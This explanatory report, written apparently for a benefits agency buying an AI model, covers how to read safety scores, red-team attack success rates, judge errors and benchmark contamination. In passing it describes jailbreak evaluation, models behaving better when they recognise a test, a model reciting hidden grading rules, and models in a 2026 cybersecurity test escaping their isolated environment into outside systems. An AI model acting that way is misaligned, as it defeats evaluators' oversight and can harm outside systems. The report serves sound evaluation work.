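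The agency only needs to know how the assistants behave in the set-up it will put on its website, so it can make a narrower claim. If it tests them in that set-up, the system × set-up variance becomes part of what it wants to measure. With four benchmarks, G rises from 0.48 to (30 + 20) / (30 + 20 + 40/4 + 10/4) = 0.80 without any extra testing. The higher figure applies only to that set-up, so it would no longer hold if the vendor replaced the search tool.

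None of this shows that the score measures the right thing. In the simulation, Kishore made the model markers reward long answers more than human markers did. Because all the model markers shared this flaw, its effect counted as a real difference between answers and raised G.

### What scaffolds and answer formats did to safety scores

Gringras tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, on four safety benchmarks, and analysed 60,112 scored answers. Each model answered the questions directly and in each of three scaffolds. In *ReAct*, the model reasons in steps and can use simple tools such as a calculator. In the *multi-agent* scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises a draft and the first copy may revise it. In *map-reduce*, the model splits the question into parts, answers each part separately and combines the answers.

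| Change from direct questions, in percentage points | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias (BBQ) | 0 | −8 | −8 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | +1 | +4 | −19 |
| Resisting sycophancy | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Refusing harmful requests but not innocent ones | −5 | 0 | +7 |
| All answers together | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

Before collecting the data, Gringras chose two points as the smallest change likely to matter for a deployment decision. By that standard, the multi-agent scaffold made no practical difference overall, but only because gains on two benchmarks offset most of a large loss on BBQ, which tests for bias. The average would have badly misled an agency worried about bias.

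The 7.3-point fall under map-reduce came partly from lost answer options. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and when the model split up a question, the calls that answered the parts almost never received the options, although the final call did. Gringras reran 200 questions with the options restored to every call. Claude Opus 4.6 had given 189 safe or correct answers when asked directly and 157 under map-reduce. With the options restored, it gave 186. Four of the five models in this test recovered between 40% and 91% of their losses, but Llama 4 recovered none, so lost options can't be the whole explanation.

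A claimant's question has no answer options for a scaffold to drop, so the agency shouldn't expect the same fall. But the question might contain other details that matter, such as "I'm a full-time student", and a scaffold that splits it up could drop those.

These results led Gringras to compare answer formats directly. Five models answered the same 220 items as multiple-choice questions and in their own words.

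| | Multiple choice | Own words | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +20 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +6 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +5 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9 |

Measured safety rose by about 5 to 20 points, while the general knowledge score fell. The size of the change also depended on the model. A buyer could make either GPT-5.2 or Opus come out ahead on sycophancy by choosing the test format. GPT-5.2 led by 57% to 42% in multiple choice, but Opus led by 75% to 60% when the models wrote their own answers.

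The main weakness of this comparison is that a program marked the multiple-choice answers and a judge model marked the free ones, so some of the gap may come from the marking. Another model checked 30 of the free answers on BBQ and found no sign of leniency, but blind marking by people would be more convincing. Whatever the cause of the gap, an agency whose assistant writes its own answers shouldn't rely on a multiple-choice score.

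A scaffold can also raise one model's score and lower another's. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus's score by 16.8 points, from 49.0% to 32.2%, and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, from 11.0% to 29.8%. A buyer comparing the two would have seen Opus's lead shrink from 38 points to about two. The average for all five models with valid sycophancy data changed by only 0.4 points. One possible reason for the opposite effects is that Opus repeated the user's political views or values in its sub-questions about twice as often as Llama 4 did. Sycophantic answers were more common when a model did this, but the study did not show that the repetition caused them.

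The wording of the instructions matters even when the scaffold stays the same. In another experiment, Gringras kept the number of calls fixed and made the instructions to check for bias more insistent. All six models scored 2 to 22 points lower on BBQ than when asked directly. When the passage contained the answer, the rate at which they said nobody could tell rose from 9% to 32%. A vendor that adds a stern warning against unfair assumptions might likewise produce an assistant that says benefit rules are unclear when they aren't.

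Other work suggests that rankings can stay similar when the scaffold changes. *SABER* (2026) ran coding agents on 100 tasks in three scaffolds and found similar safety rankings, with correlations between 0.88 and 0.97 for the share of safe outcomes. However, the share of runs in which the agent was incapable of the task was 11% in one scaffold and 21% and 22% in the others.

An agent that can't finish a task has fewer chances to do damage. In *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests office agents in simulated workspaces, the more capable models completed almost no tasks without extra instructions. Adding either packaged instructions, called skills, or a general "meta prompt" raised their success rate to about 55–60%. The skills also led to more unsafe actions, and the meta prompt counteracted that increase. A good safety score for a model tested without extra instructions may therefore mean only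 that it couldn't do much.

### Why the interval matters more than the estimate

Gringras also calculated G for the models' overall safety scores, treating benchmarks and scaffolds as conditions that could have been different. The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. The combination of model and benchmark accounted for 59% of the variance, the largest share.

The interval is too wide to conclude from the 0.251 estimate that an overall safety score is a poor guide to which model is safer. The data are compatible with a true value near 0, which would make the ranking worthless outside the original test, and with one near 0.879, which would make it quite dependable.

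The interval is so wide mainly because the calculation used only five models (Gemini had no valid sycophancy results). About 52,000 answers give precise scores for those five, but five models are too few to estimate precisely how much models differ. Kishore's simulation had the same problem with three model markers, where the interval for the variance in how severely they marked ran from 0.02 to 4.14.

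Reasonable changes to the analysis also changed the estimate substantially. It was 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and 0.37 when Gringras used a different method that could include Gemini's valid results. Gringras projects a G of 0.51 for a test with 8 scaffolds and 12 benchmarks, but that projection depends on the same five models.

These figures come from the October 2026 version of the paper. The March version gave G as 0.000, with an interval from 0 to 0.752, and later work has repeated the lower estimate. Khan and Hadfield-Menell, for example, cite the study as reporting "near-zero cross-benchmark generalizability". That was too strong even for the March figures, because the interval was so wide. A coefficient of exactly zero can also be an artefact of the method, because the calculation sometimes produces a negative variance estimate. Variance can't be negative, so researchers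 by convention replace the estimate with zero, as in *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026).

Gringras concludes that a single composite score is not a defensible basis for deciding whether to deploy a model. That seems right if the burden of proof is on the test, as Cronbach and Meehl held. But the study does not prove that composite scores are reliable, as a vendor might claim, or useless, as a critic might.

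### Separating the model from the tester and the judge

The agency may find no ready-made benchmark that covers its benefits in the languages its claimants speak. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for Norwegian public services. The paper's tool, SimpleAudit, uses three language models. The *auditor* plays a user and questions the *target*, the model under test, over several turns. The *judge* then grades the conversation from 0 (a critical failure) to 4, and SimpleAudit converts the average grade to a score out of 100.

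Without an answer key, the researchers looked for other evidence that the scores reflect the target's behaviour. They compared ordinary models with copies whose tendency to refuse had been removed. When the auditor and judge were capable enough, an ordinary model's run outscored a modified copy's run at least 89% of the time.

They then split the variance among the three roles using *partial η²*, which is the variance a role explains divided by the sum of that variance and the variance that no role explains.

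| Role | All targets | Ordinary targets only |
|---|---|---|
| Target | **0.52** | **0.86** |
| Auditor | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| Judge | 0.25 | 0.69 |

Each figure has its own denominator, so they need not add up to one, and 0.52 doesn't mean that the target explains 52% of the variance. The target had the largest effect in both columns, but among ordinary models the effects of the auditor and judge were not much smaller. The agency will be comparing ordinary models, because no bidder will offer an assistant stripped of its safeguards.

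Using the same auditor and judge for every bidder removes part of the problem. If the judge is equally harsh to two bidders, its harshness cancels out of the difference between their scores. The auditor's effect doesn't cancel as easily. When Gautam and colleagues used a very capable auditor, all the ordinary models got similarly low scores, which hid the differences between them.

Some scores fail this check. Gautam and colleagues also applied it to Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic. For Petri's "admirable" rating, the figures were 0.26 for the judge and 0.20 for the target, too close to show whether the judge or the target had the larger effect.

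They recommend ten runs. For a typical scenario with an ordinary model, one run was 8.3 points from the ten-run average, and an average of nine runs was 0.9 points away. The 0.9 understates the error because the nine runs were among the ten. If runs are independent, a single-run difference of 8.3 points implies that a ten-run average is still nearly three points from its long-run value. The error is smaller for an average over many scenarios.

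A trial comparison tested two models that a Norwegian agency might run on its own computers. The largest version of Borealis scored 43.7, and the largest version of Gemma 3 scored 37.6. Borealis also had fewer critical failures overall (15.3% against 22.8%), but it had more than Gemma on questions about language, despite a slightly higher average score on them.

In a separate comparison, Qwen3.5 models scored 21 to 45 points higher on English scenarios than on Norwegian ones, while Gemma models scored 10 to 22 points higher on Norwegian. The English and Norwegian sets covered different topics, so language may not be the only cause. Still, the benefits agency shouldn't assume that the best assistant in English is also the best in its claimants' other languages.

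Gautam and colleagues say that passing their checks does not establish construct validity. They used the same eight scenarios throughout their variance analysis, so it doesn't measure how much the scores would change with different scenarios.

### A procedure for the benefits agency

With only three bidders, the agency can't estimate G usefully, but it can test the assistants under the conditions it expects and see how much the results change.

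1. **Copy whatever will stay the same in use.** Each vendor should supply the system it would install, with its system prompt, search tool, filters, tools and a recorded model version. The assistants should answer in their own words, using the agency's current rules. Realistic conditions may also make it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested.
2. **Use one marking method.** The same judge model and instructions should mark all three assistants, since a change of scorer can move results by tens of points. Caseworkers should re-mark a sample.
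3. **Vary whatever will vary in use.** Claimants will write in several languages, make spelling mistakes and bury the important fact in a long story. The search tool will sometimes find an old page or nothing at all. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small pilot to find out which of these factors matter most, so that the agency can spend most of its testing budget on them.
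4. **Read some transcripts before believing a large shift.** One of Gringras's scoring programs mistook the "I" in sentences such as "I can determine that" for an answer letter. This produced an apparent gap of 48 points between two commercial agent frameworks, which fell to 15 after the correction.
5. **Set a tolerance before seeing the results.** Two points may suit some purchases, but the agency should work out its own figure from the number of people affected. If 20,000 claimants a year ask questions that the rules leave open, a fall of five points in admitting gaps means 1,000 more invented rules.

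Suppose the agency decides that five points is the most it can tolerate. It asks each assistant 500 questions that the rules leave open, once with the search tool working and once with the tool finding nothing. The results are invented:

| | Good answers lost | Good answers gained | Fall in score | 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65 | 10 | 11 points | 7.7 to 14.3 | Stop |
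| B | 12 | 7 | 1 point | −0.7 to 2.7 | Continue |
| C | 40 | 10 | 6 points | 3.3 to 8.7 | Test more |

The interval's margin of error is calculated from the answers that changed. If the assistant loses L good answers and gains M on n questions, the margin is about 1.96 × √(L + M − (L − M)²/n) / n. For C, this is 2.7 points.

A's whole interval lies above five points, so the agency should stop the purchase unless the vendor fixes the fault and A passes a new test. B's whole interval lies below five. C's interval includes five, so the agency should ask more questions before it decides. It should apply the rule separately to each condition, language and kind of error. A drop in score under conditions that claimants will never meet, such as multiple-choice questions, is no reason to reject an assistant.

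## Reading red-team results

The bids also include red-team reports, with attack success rates of 7% for A, 2% for B and 4% for C. These figures are harder to interpret than the honesty scores because each vendor's attackers chose their own requests and decided when to give up.

A single failure is the easiest result to interpret. If a tester gets C to coach a claimant through a false declaration of income, and a person confirms it by reading the transcript, then C can do this. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) call this use of red teaming an "existence proof" and do not object to it.

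But *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, by Microsoft's red team (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), lists some of what a single failure doesn't show: how likely the same prompt is to work again, why it worked, and which other prompts would work. C might fail this way in one conversation out of three or one in a million. An agency that wants to know which needs a failure rate, and a rate requires much more explanation than a transcript does.

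### What the rate is an estimate of

Chouldechova and colleagues begin with a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the standard one. This difference is a fact about the patients in the trial. The claim that future patients would also do better is an inference that depends on how the researchers chose those patients. Calling the new treatment "superior" is a further judgement, because it might cost more or have worse side effects.

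B's 2% is lower than A's 7%, and nobody disputes that as a fact about two sets of attacks. The agency wants to conclude that B would hold up better against future attackers. To do that it has to treat each rate as an estimate of some larger quantity, as a poll is an estimate of how a whole country would vote. Chouldechova and colleagues define that quantity by three things:

- **Success criteria.** These are the rules for which answers count as bad behaviour, as an expert would apply them. The judge, whether a person or a model, is an imperfect substitute for that expert.
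- **A distribution of goals.** This covers the harmful things that attackers might want and how common each one is. The requests in the test are a sample from it.
- **Conditions.** These include what the attackers know, what they can access, and what resources they have.

For a single attempt at each goal, the quantity is

α = P(the answer meets the success criteria)

for a goal drawn at random from the distribution, under the stated conditions. The attack success rate estimates α. If the vendor leaves out any of the three, nobody can say what its rate estimates.

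Two rates support a comparison if they meet two requirements. *Conceptual coherence* means that the underlying quantities are worth comparing, and *measurement validity* means that each rate accurately measures its own quantity. Of the four levels from a word to a score, the first requirement concerns the definition and the second concerns the instrument. Running more attacks would narrow the margin of error but wouldn't fix a failure to meet either requirement.

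### One attempt or fifty

Despite its name, an attack success rate often counts goals rather than attacks. Suppose a red team makes ten attempts at each of 100 requests. One request works every time, 20 work once, and 79 never work. The team could report any of these:

| What the team counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 30 of 1,000 | 3% |
| Requests that worked at least once | 21 of 100 | 21% |
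| Requests that worked every time | 1 of 100 | 1% |

All three kinds of count are in use. *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a security test for agents, divides successes by attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes the at-least-once rule as common. *The Great Pretender* (2026) shows that the success rate can drop sharply when an attack has to keep working over ten repeats, because some attacks had succeeded only by luck.

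Developers' own documents can leave unclear how harmful responses were counted. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses in four cases out of 328 prompts, or 1.2%. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt. Users receive individual responses, so the share of responses that were harmful also matters. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, that share could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%.

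The at-least-once rate also rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt has the same chance p of working, and the attempts are independent, then

P(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt independently has a p = 1% chance of fooling the assistant, the chance that at least one of K = 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39.5%. One vendor could truthfully report the 1% rate per attempt and another the 39.5% rate over 50 attempts for the same product.

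This could reverse the order of A and B. Suppose B's 2% is the share of single attempts that worked, while A's 7% is the share of requests that worked at least once in fifty attempts. By the formula, B would fail on about 64% of requests if its attackers also had fifty attempts at each.

But the agency shouldn't use the formula to convert one vendor's figure into another's, because requests differ in difficulty. If half of them have a 2% chance per attempt and the other half have none, the average chance is still 1%, but fifty attempts at each request succeed on only 32% of them. If one request in a hundred always works and the rest never do, the rate stays at 1% however often the attackers try. Attackers also learn from their failures, so their attempts aren't independent. The agency needs the record of attempts, or a new test with the same number of attempts per request for every vendor.

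Chouldechova and colleagues found this mistake in published research. Huang and colleagues (2023) reported success rates of 89% for their own jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and 31% for an established one. Their method had 392 attempts at each request, while the established one had a single attempt. A method that works on 1% of attempts would succeed at least once in 392 independent attempts about 98% of the time. The comparison is like the one in the medical example between two-year survival on one treatment and three-year survival on another.

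Chouldechova and colleagues also tested whether elaborate jailbreaks do better than asking repeatedly. An earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks had given each about 50 chances, and the best reached a success rate of 88% on a version of Llama 2. When Chouldechova and colleagues put the same requests to that model unaltered, 50 times each, at a setting that made its answers highly variable, 83% of the requests worked at least once. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but most of the other jailbreaks had scored below 60%, well under the rate for repetition alone.

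Nguyen and colleagues saw the ranking of two methods reverse on one model. The first method led by 64% to 32% when it got five separate searches and the second got a single try. When they cut the first to one search and gave the second five tries, the first trailed by 16% to 66%. The number of searches and the number of answers changed together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each mattered.

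The at-least-once rate may still be useful to the agency, because a determined fraudster can ask the benefits assistant fifty times. The single-attempt rate is more relevant to a claimant who gets bad advice by accident. The agency should choose between the two rates before it sees which vendor does better on each.

Attack success rates also compare poorly across different kinds of harm. If B's attackers succeed on 1% of fraud requests and 5% of privacy requests, the privacy requests may simply have been easier. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving someone a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. The rates would be comparable if both sets of requests reflected what real users ask, because each rate would then describe how often that failure happens in use.

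### Harmless requests and uneven judges

Even when two rates are meant to measure the same thing, the requests may not be harmful, in which case a high rate is weak evidence about safety. The comparison of 17 jailbreaks used 160 requests that supposedly broke AI companies' usage policies. Models complied with 31% to 52% of them without any jailbreak, and with up to 94% in some categories. One request in the adult content category was for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests on political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that complying would clearly break it in one case, arguably break it in seven, and clearly not break it in two.

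The agency could easily run into this problem, because many innocent questions about benefits look suspicious. If a red team counts those questions as fraud requests, an assistant that answers them well will have a higher attack success rate than one that refuses them.

The judge can also be wrong more often about one assistant than another, and even equal accuracy doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two assistants each succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. Yet the expected measured success rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge catches 76% of real successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures for the first assistant, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% for the second. Using one judge for every bidder is therefore fair only if it makes each kind of mistake at the same rate for all of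 them.

In published results, switching judges has changed which model looks more vulnerable, as well as the success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results in which a rule-based check gave one attack a success rate of 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36% respectively. Nguyen and colleagues found a larger gap for one method, which scored 96.0% when any answer without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, and 2.7% when a judge model checked for specific and convincing help. They read 50 of the answers from one model and found that 31 only restated the request.

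### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If people mark a sample of the same answers, the agency can estimate how often the judge errs and adjust the rate. *Sensitivity* is the share of real successes that the judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of failed attacks that it correctly leaves unflagged. The correction comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to judge models:

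corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the observed success rate is 20% and the judge has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the corrected rate is (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.80 = 12.5%. In 1,000 attempts, about 125 succeeded, and the judge correctly flagged 112 or 113 of them. It also wrongly flagged 87 or 88 of the 875 that failed, for a total of 200 flagged attempts.

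Suppose a second vendor's assistant tends to discuss a forbidden topic at length before declining to help. The judge mistakes more of these refusals for successful attacks, so its specificity falls to 85% for that assistant's answers. The same observed rate of 20% now corrects to 0.05 / 0.75, or about 6.7%. The two vendors had the same observed rate, but attackers succeeded almost twice as often against the first.

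The low rates in the three bids depend heavily on the judge's specificity. With 90% specificity, B's 2% would correct to −10%, which is impossible. A judge that wrongly flagged a tenth of failed attacks would have produced a rate far above 2%, so this one must have done better on B's answers. If caseworkers marked 200 failed attacks on B and found that the judge had wrongly flagged four, its estimated specificity would be about 98%, with a 95% interval from roughly 95% to 99.5%. With 90% sensitivity, B's corrected rate could then be anything from zero to 1.6%, even before allowing for chance variation in the 2%.

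*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the denominator gets close to zero. Reusing the judge's error rates from one vendor for another also assumes that the rates are the same for both, which the agency is trying to find out.

The formula applies to single answers. When one success in fifty attempts is enough to count a request as successful, the judge has fifty chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly flags 1% of failed attempts, independently each time, would report success on about 39.5% of requests even if no attack had worked. This is the earlier calculation with the judge's errors in place of the assistant's. Someone therefore has to check the judge on the whole procedure, including how it picks one answer out of many.

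*A Coin Flip for Safety*, a 2026 study, compared four judge models with human labels drawn from a set of 6,642 answers to red-team attacks. In a sample balanced between harmful and harmless answers, the judges were right only slightly more often than chance. They would do much better over a whole red-team exercise, which includes many easy refusals. The study left most of those out because people labeled only answers that another judge had already flagged. But flagged answers are the ones that vendors count as successful attacks. On one small model, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after the researchers accounted for false alarms.

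### How much a clean report is worth

If C's vendor commissions another exercise and the attackers find nothing, the headline will be the same whether they were experts with two weeks and full access to the system or temporary staff with an afternoon and a list of old attacks. It will also be the same whether they stopped on a date set in advance or stopped after the vendor had patched every failure and one final round found none.

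Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-team exercises and methods and found engagements that lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks. Instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words. Some instructions named one kind of harm, while others told the attackers to look for anything.

They then had a model carry out 22,500 attacks on five models, including itself, changing only the instructions. A typical change in the kind of harm the instructions named multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a change in the model under attack. These changes would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples (22% against 14%), but the instructions came from only five templates, so some other feature of those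 templates may be responsible. Much of the instructions' effect came from naming a different harm rather than from wording. This is reason enough for the agency to ask which harms a red team was told to look for, since a team told to look for hate speech may never try to get an ex-partner's address.

Kaur offers a way to work out how much a clean result should change a buyer's mind. It depends on two probabilities: how often this red team would find a fault in an unsafe assistant, and how often it would find one in an acceptable assistant. A clean result multiplies the odds that the assistant is unsafe by

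(1 − chance of finding a fault if unsafe) / (1 − chance of finding a fault if acceptable)

The table starts from even odds. The first two pairs of rates are Kaur's illustrations, and the third is invented for comparison.

| Red team | Finds a fault if unsafe | Finds a fault if acceptable | Chance the assistant is unsafe after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, and rarely troubled by trivial faults | 90% | 10% | 10% |
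| Skilled, but finds something in nearly everything | 90% | 85% | 40% |
| Hurried | 20% | 5% | 46% |

The agency learns almost nothing from the hurried team's clean report. To estimate how likely the procedure is to produce a clean report on a faulty assistant, a tester needs a positive control, an assistant known to have the fault. Kaur writes that developers often build such models but almost never report how many faults the procedure finds in them. The probability of a clean report on an acceptable assistant is harder to estimate, because someone first has to establish that an assistant is acceptable.

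Counting prompts can overstate the evidence from a red-team exercise. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, adapting each one to the last answer, has run one campaign, not a hundred independent trials. A second independent trial requires another person to start from the beginning without seeing the first expert's notes.

Kaur also argues against dismissing clean results altogether. If the true rate of harm is 1%, a run of 520 independent prompts with no harm is about 14 times less likely than if the rate is 0.5%. But it is only about 1.3 times less likely at a rate of 0.1% than at 0.05%. A clean result on a fixed random sample of prompts therefore puts an upper limit on the failure rate and can be good evidence about common failures, but it is very weak evidence about rare ones.

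When a judge model reports no failures, the agency's caseworkers should read some of the conversations it passed. If the judge never raises a false alarm, the correction formula leaves an observed 0% at 0%, whether the judge catches nine in ten real failures or hardly any. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judge models checking transaction agents, concludes that without independent human data, a 0% rate from such a judge puts no limit on the true rate.

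### What to require from vendors

Combining the recommendations of Chouldechova, Nguyen, Kaur, Feffer and their colleagues, the agency could ask each vendor to state:

- what counted as a success, who or what decided, and how borderline answers were treated
- which harms the team looked for, how it chose the requests, and what instructions the attackers received
- which version of the assistant they attacked, with which filters and tools
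- who the attackers were, what they could access and how many hours they spent
- how many attempts each request got, what made the team stop, and the exact counts behind every percentage
- how often the unaltered requests worked when the testers repeated them the same number of times
- the judge's sensitivity and specificity on this assistant's own answers
- what the same procedure found in a system with known faults
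- every confirmed serious failure, and what the vendor did about it

Vendors may have good reason not to publish the exact instructions. Feffer and colleagues suggest describing the instructions' main features instead, such as their length, the harms they name and whether they include examples. Many vendors will find the rest of the list unfamiliar. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate given with the exact numbers of failures and trials.

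### Finding faults rather than ranking vendors

Red teamers could fairly reply that most of these objections concern a use of their results that they never intended. Bullwinkel and colleagues state that "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking". Benchmarks make comparison easy, but they cover only harms that somebody has already thought of. A red team can follow up an odd answer, combine weaknesses in different parts of a product and discover a new kind of harm. Standardising this work to get comparable rates would remove much of its usefulness.

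This defence seems right, and it also limits what a vendor can claim. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) object to treating red teaming as a cure for every risk, which they say verges on "security theater". A vendor that cites a 2% rate as evidence that its product is better than a rival's is using red teaming as a measurement, so it can't excuse the missing details by calling red teaming exploratory.

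Cybersecurity red teams have a more useful arrangement. According to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), they agree on goals, rules and reporting with the host organisation before they attack. They then have to demonstrate each weakness and explain the risk, and the host has to work with them on a fix.

The benefits agency could hire one red team to test all three assistants, with members who know how benefit fraud works and others who have claimed benefits. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend playing ordinary users as well as hostile ones. They think a harmful answer is probably worse when the user wasn't trying to get it. If the team finds that A reveals an ex-partner's address, A's vendor should have to fix it before any claimant uses the assistant, even if the attack worked only once in a thousand attempts. The agency can then write new questions that test for that failure and put them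 to B and C too.

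## Allowing for vendors and models that adapt to the test

If the agency announces that its new questions will decide the contract, vendors have a reason to prepare for them, and a high score may no longer measure what it did before. Test questions can get into a model's training data. A vendor can raise the score without improving the assistant. The model may also recognise the test and behave better than it would with a claimant. These problems produce different evidence, so the agency has to check for each one.

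### Test questions in the training data

Developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, which includes many published benchmarks. A model trained on a benchmark's questions and answers can pass it from memory. This is usually called *contamination*, and for years the evidence for it was mostly indirect, such as lower scores on newly written questions of the same kind.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) offers more direct evidence from four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers showed each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the answers, and one reproduced a typing error, "examble". The researchers counted a question as leaked only if its text, any answer options and the reference answer all matched the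 original.

The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmark entries, marking every leaked question wrong.

| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong | Share of HumanEval (a coding test) leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | **85.2** | 68.6 | 96% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 | 74% |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | **78.6** | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 | 9% |

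ERNIE fell from first place to last after the adjustment for leaked questions. The adjusted figure may understate its ability, because it might have solved some of those questions without having seen them. It solved every HumanEval problem but could recite all except six, so its score there is almost no evidence of how well it codes. The strict matching rule also misses paraphrases, so a model with no detected leaks may still have seen some of the questions. All 20 entries test knowledge or skill, but most honesty and refusal benchmarks are also public and could leak in the same way.

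Leaks can also affect models trained as agents. In one task from Terminal-Bench, a test for agents, the model must harmonise a tune in the style of Bach. The instructions give no vocal ranges, but the hidden marking program checks them. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges. It stated hidden rules while working on 9 of 63 tasks, and its predecessor did so on 1. However, a judge model did the counting, and a capable model could guess some of the rules. An earlier finding cited in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* is harder to explain away. The model kept following a hidden rule after someone had edited the task to contradict it.

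Keeping the questions private is the obvious remedy, but Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, argue that it closes only one of five routes. For the benefits agency, the five might look like this:

| Route | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Someone posts the test questions online | Keep the questions private |
| Derivative | The questions retell published appeal decisions | Write questions that combine several sources |
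| Temporal | A court settles an open question before the model's training ends | Use questions that were still open when training ended |
| Distributional | Every question follows one template, and the vendor trains on lookalikes | Change names, amounts and irrelevant details, and compare scores |
| Acquired | The assistant's search tool finds the answer key during the test | Isolate the test and read the transcripts |

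Whether earlier exposure to test material matters depends on what the score is meant to show. The agency wants its assistant to know the housing benefit handbook, so memorising it is not a problem. But if the assistant has memorised which of the agency's test questions have no answer, its score for admitting gaps is not evidence that it will admit them when asked new questions.

A test's designers can't rule out the acquired route in advance, because it depends on what the model does during a particular run. In July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into outside systems. The benefits agency is unlikely to face anything that extreme, but it should check which pages the search tool opened.

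Few developers give buyers enough information to judge any of this. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders examine 41 documents, none of which addressed all five routes. Only 13% reported the elicitation budget, which is the effort testers put into drawing out the model's best performance. These counts are rough because the coders often disagreed about which questions applied to a document.

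The agency can't run the continuation test on a finished chatbot, but it can rewrite familiar questions and see whether scores fall. On 89 coding tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0% when testers changed the requirements or starting code, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The changes may have made some tasks harder, so memorisation may not explain the whole drop. The agency could reduce this problem by asking caseworkers to rate the difficulty of both versions without telling them which is the original.

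Another check, for multiple-choice tests, is to hide a wrong option and ask the model to supply it. A model can rarely work out the exact wording from the question, so one that reproduces it has probably seen the item before. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) used this check on three leading models and found that they guessed the hidden option much less often for newly generated questions than for existing benchmarks. These rates can overstate memorisation if the options follow a pattern.

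A standard benchmark can become unusable within one procurement cycle. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of software engineering tasks, in August 2024, and many developers reported scores on it when announcing new models. OpenAI stopped reporting the score in February 2026, and *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives training leakage and flawed tests as the reasons. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that companies use such scores to choose which tools to buy. He wants every leaderboard to publish an audit trail that includes leakage checks, any hidden requirements in the tests, and a second score on a cleaner subset of the questions. A buyer could ask a vendor for the same things.

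### Reporting the best of many attempts

A vendor can also get an inflated score without any leak, by testing many versions and publishing the best result. The best-documented dispute about this concerns Chatbot Arena, a website that rates models using votes from users on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena in the run-up to Llama 4's release. Developers could see how each version did and publish only the one they liked. The paper discloses that several of its authors worked for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

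Every rating contains some luck, and the highest of several ratings usually contains more good luck than bad. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replied that the two margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer that can discard the lower of two noisy scores benefits from the noise.

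It is less clear how much a vendor gains from testing many versions. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points. LMArena objected that they had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. It estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in. The simulated versions differed in quality, so some of the 50 points came from finding a better version. LMArena's estimate includes only the gain from luck, which is the part that should worry a buyer.

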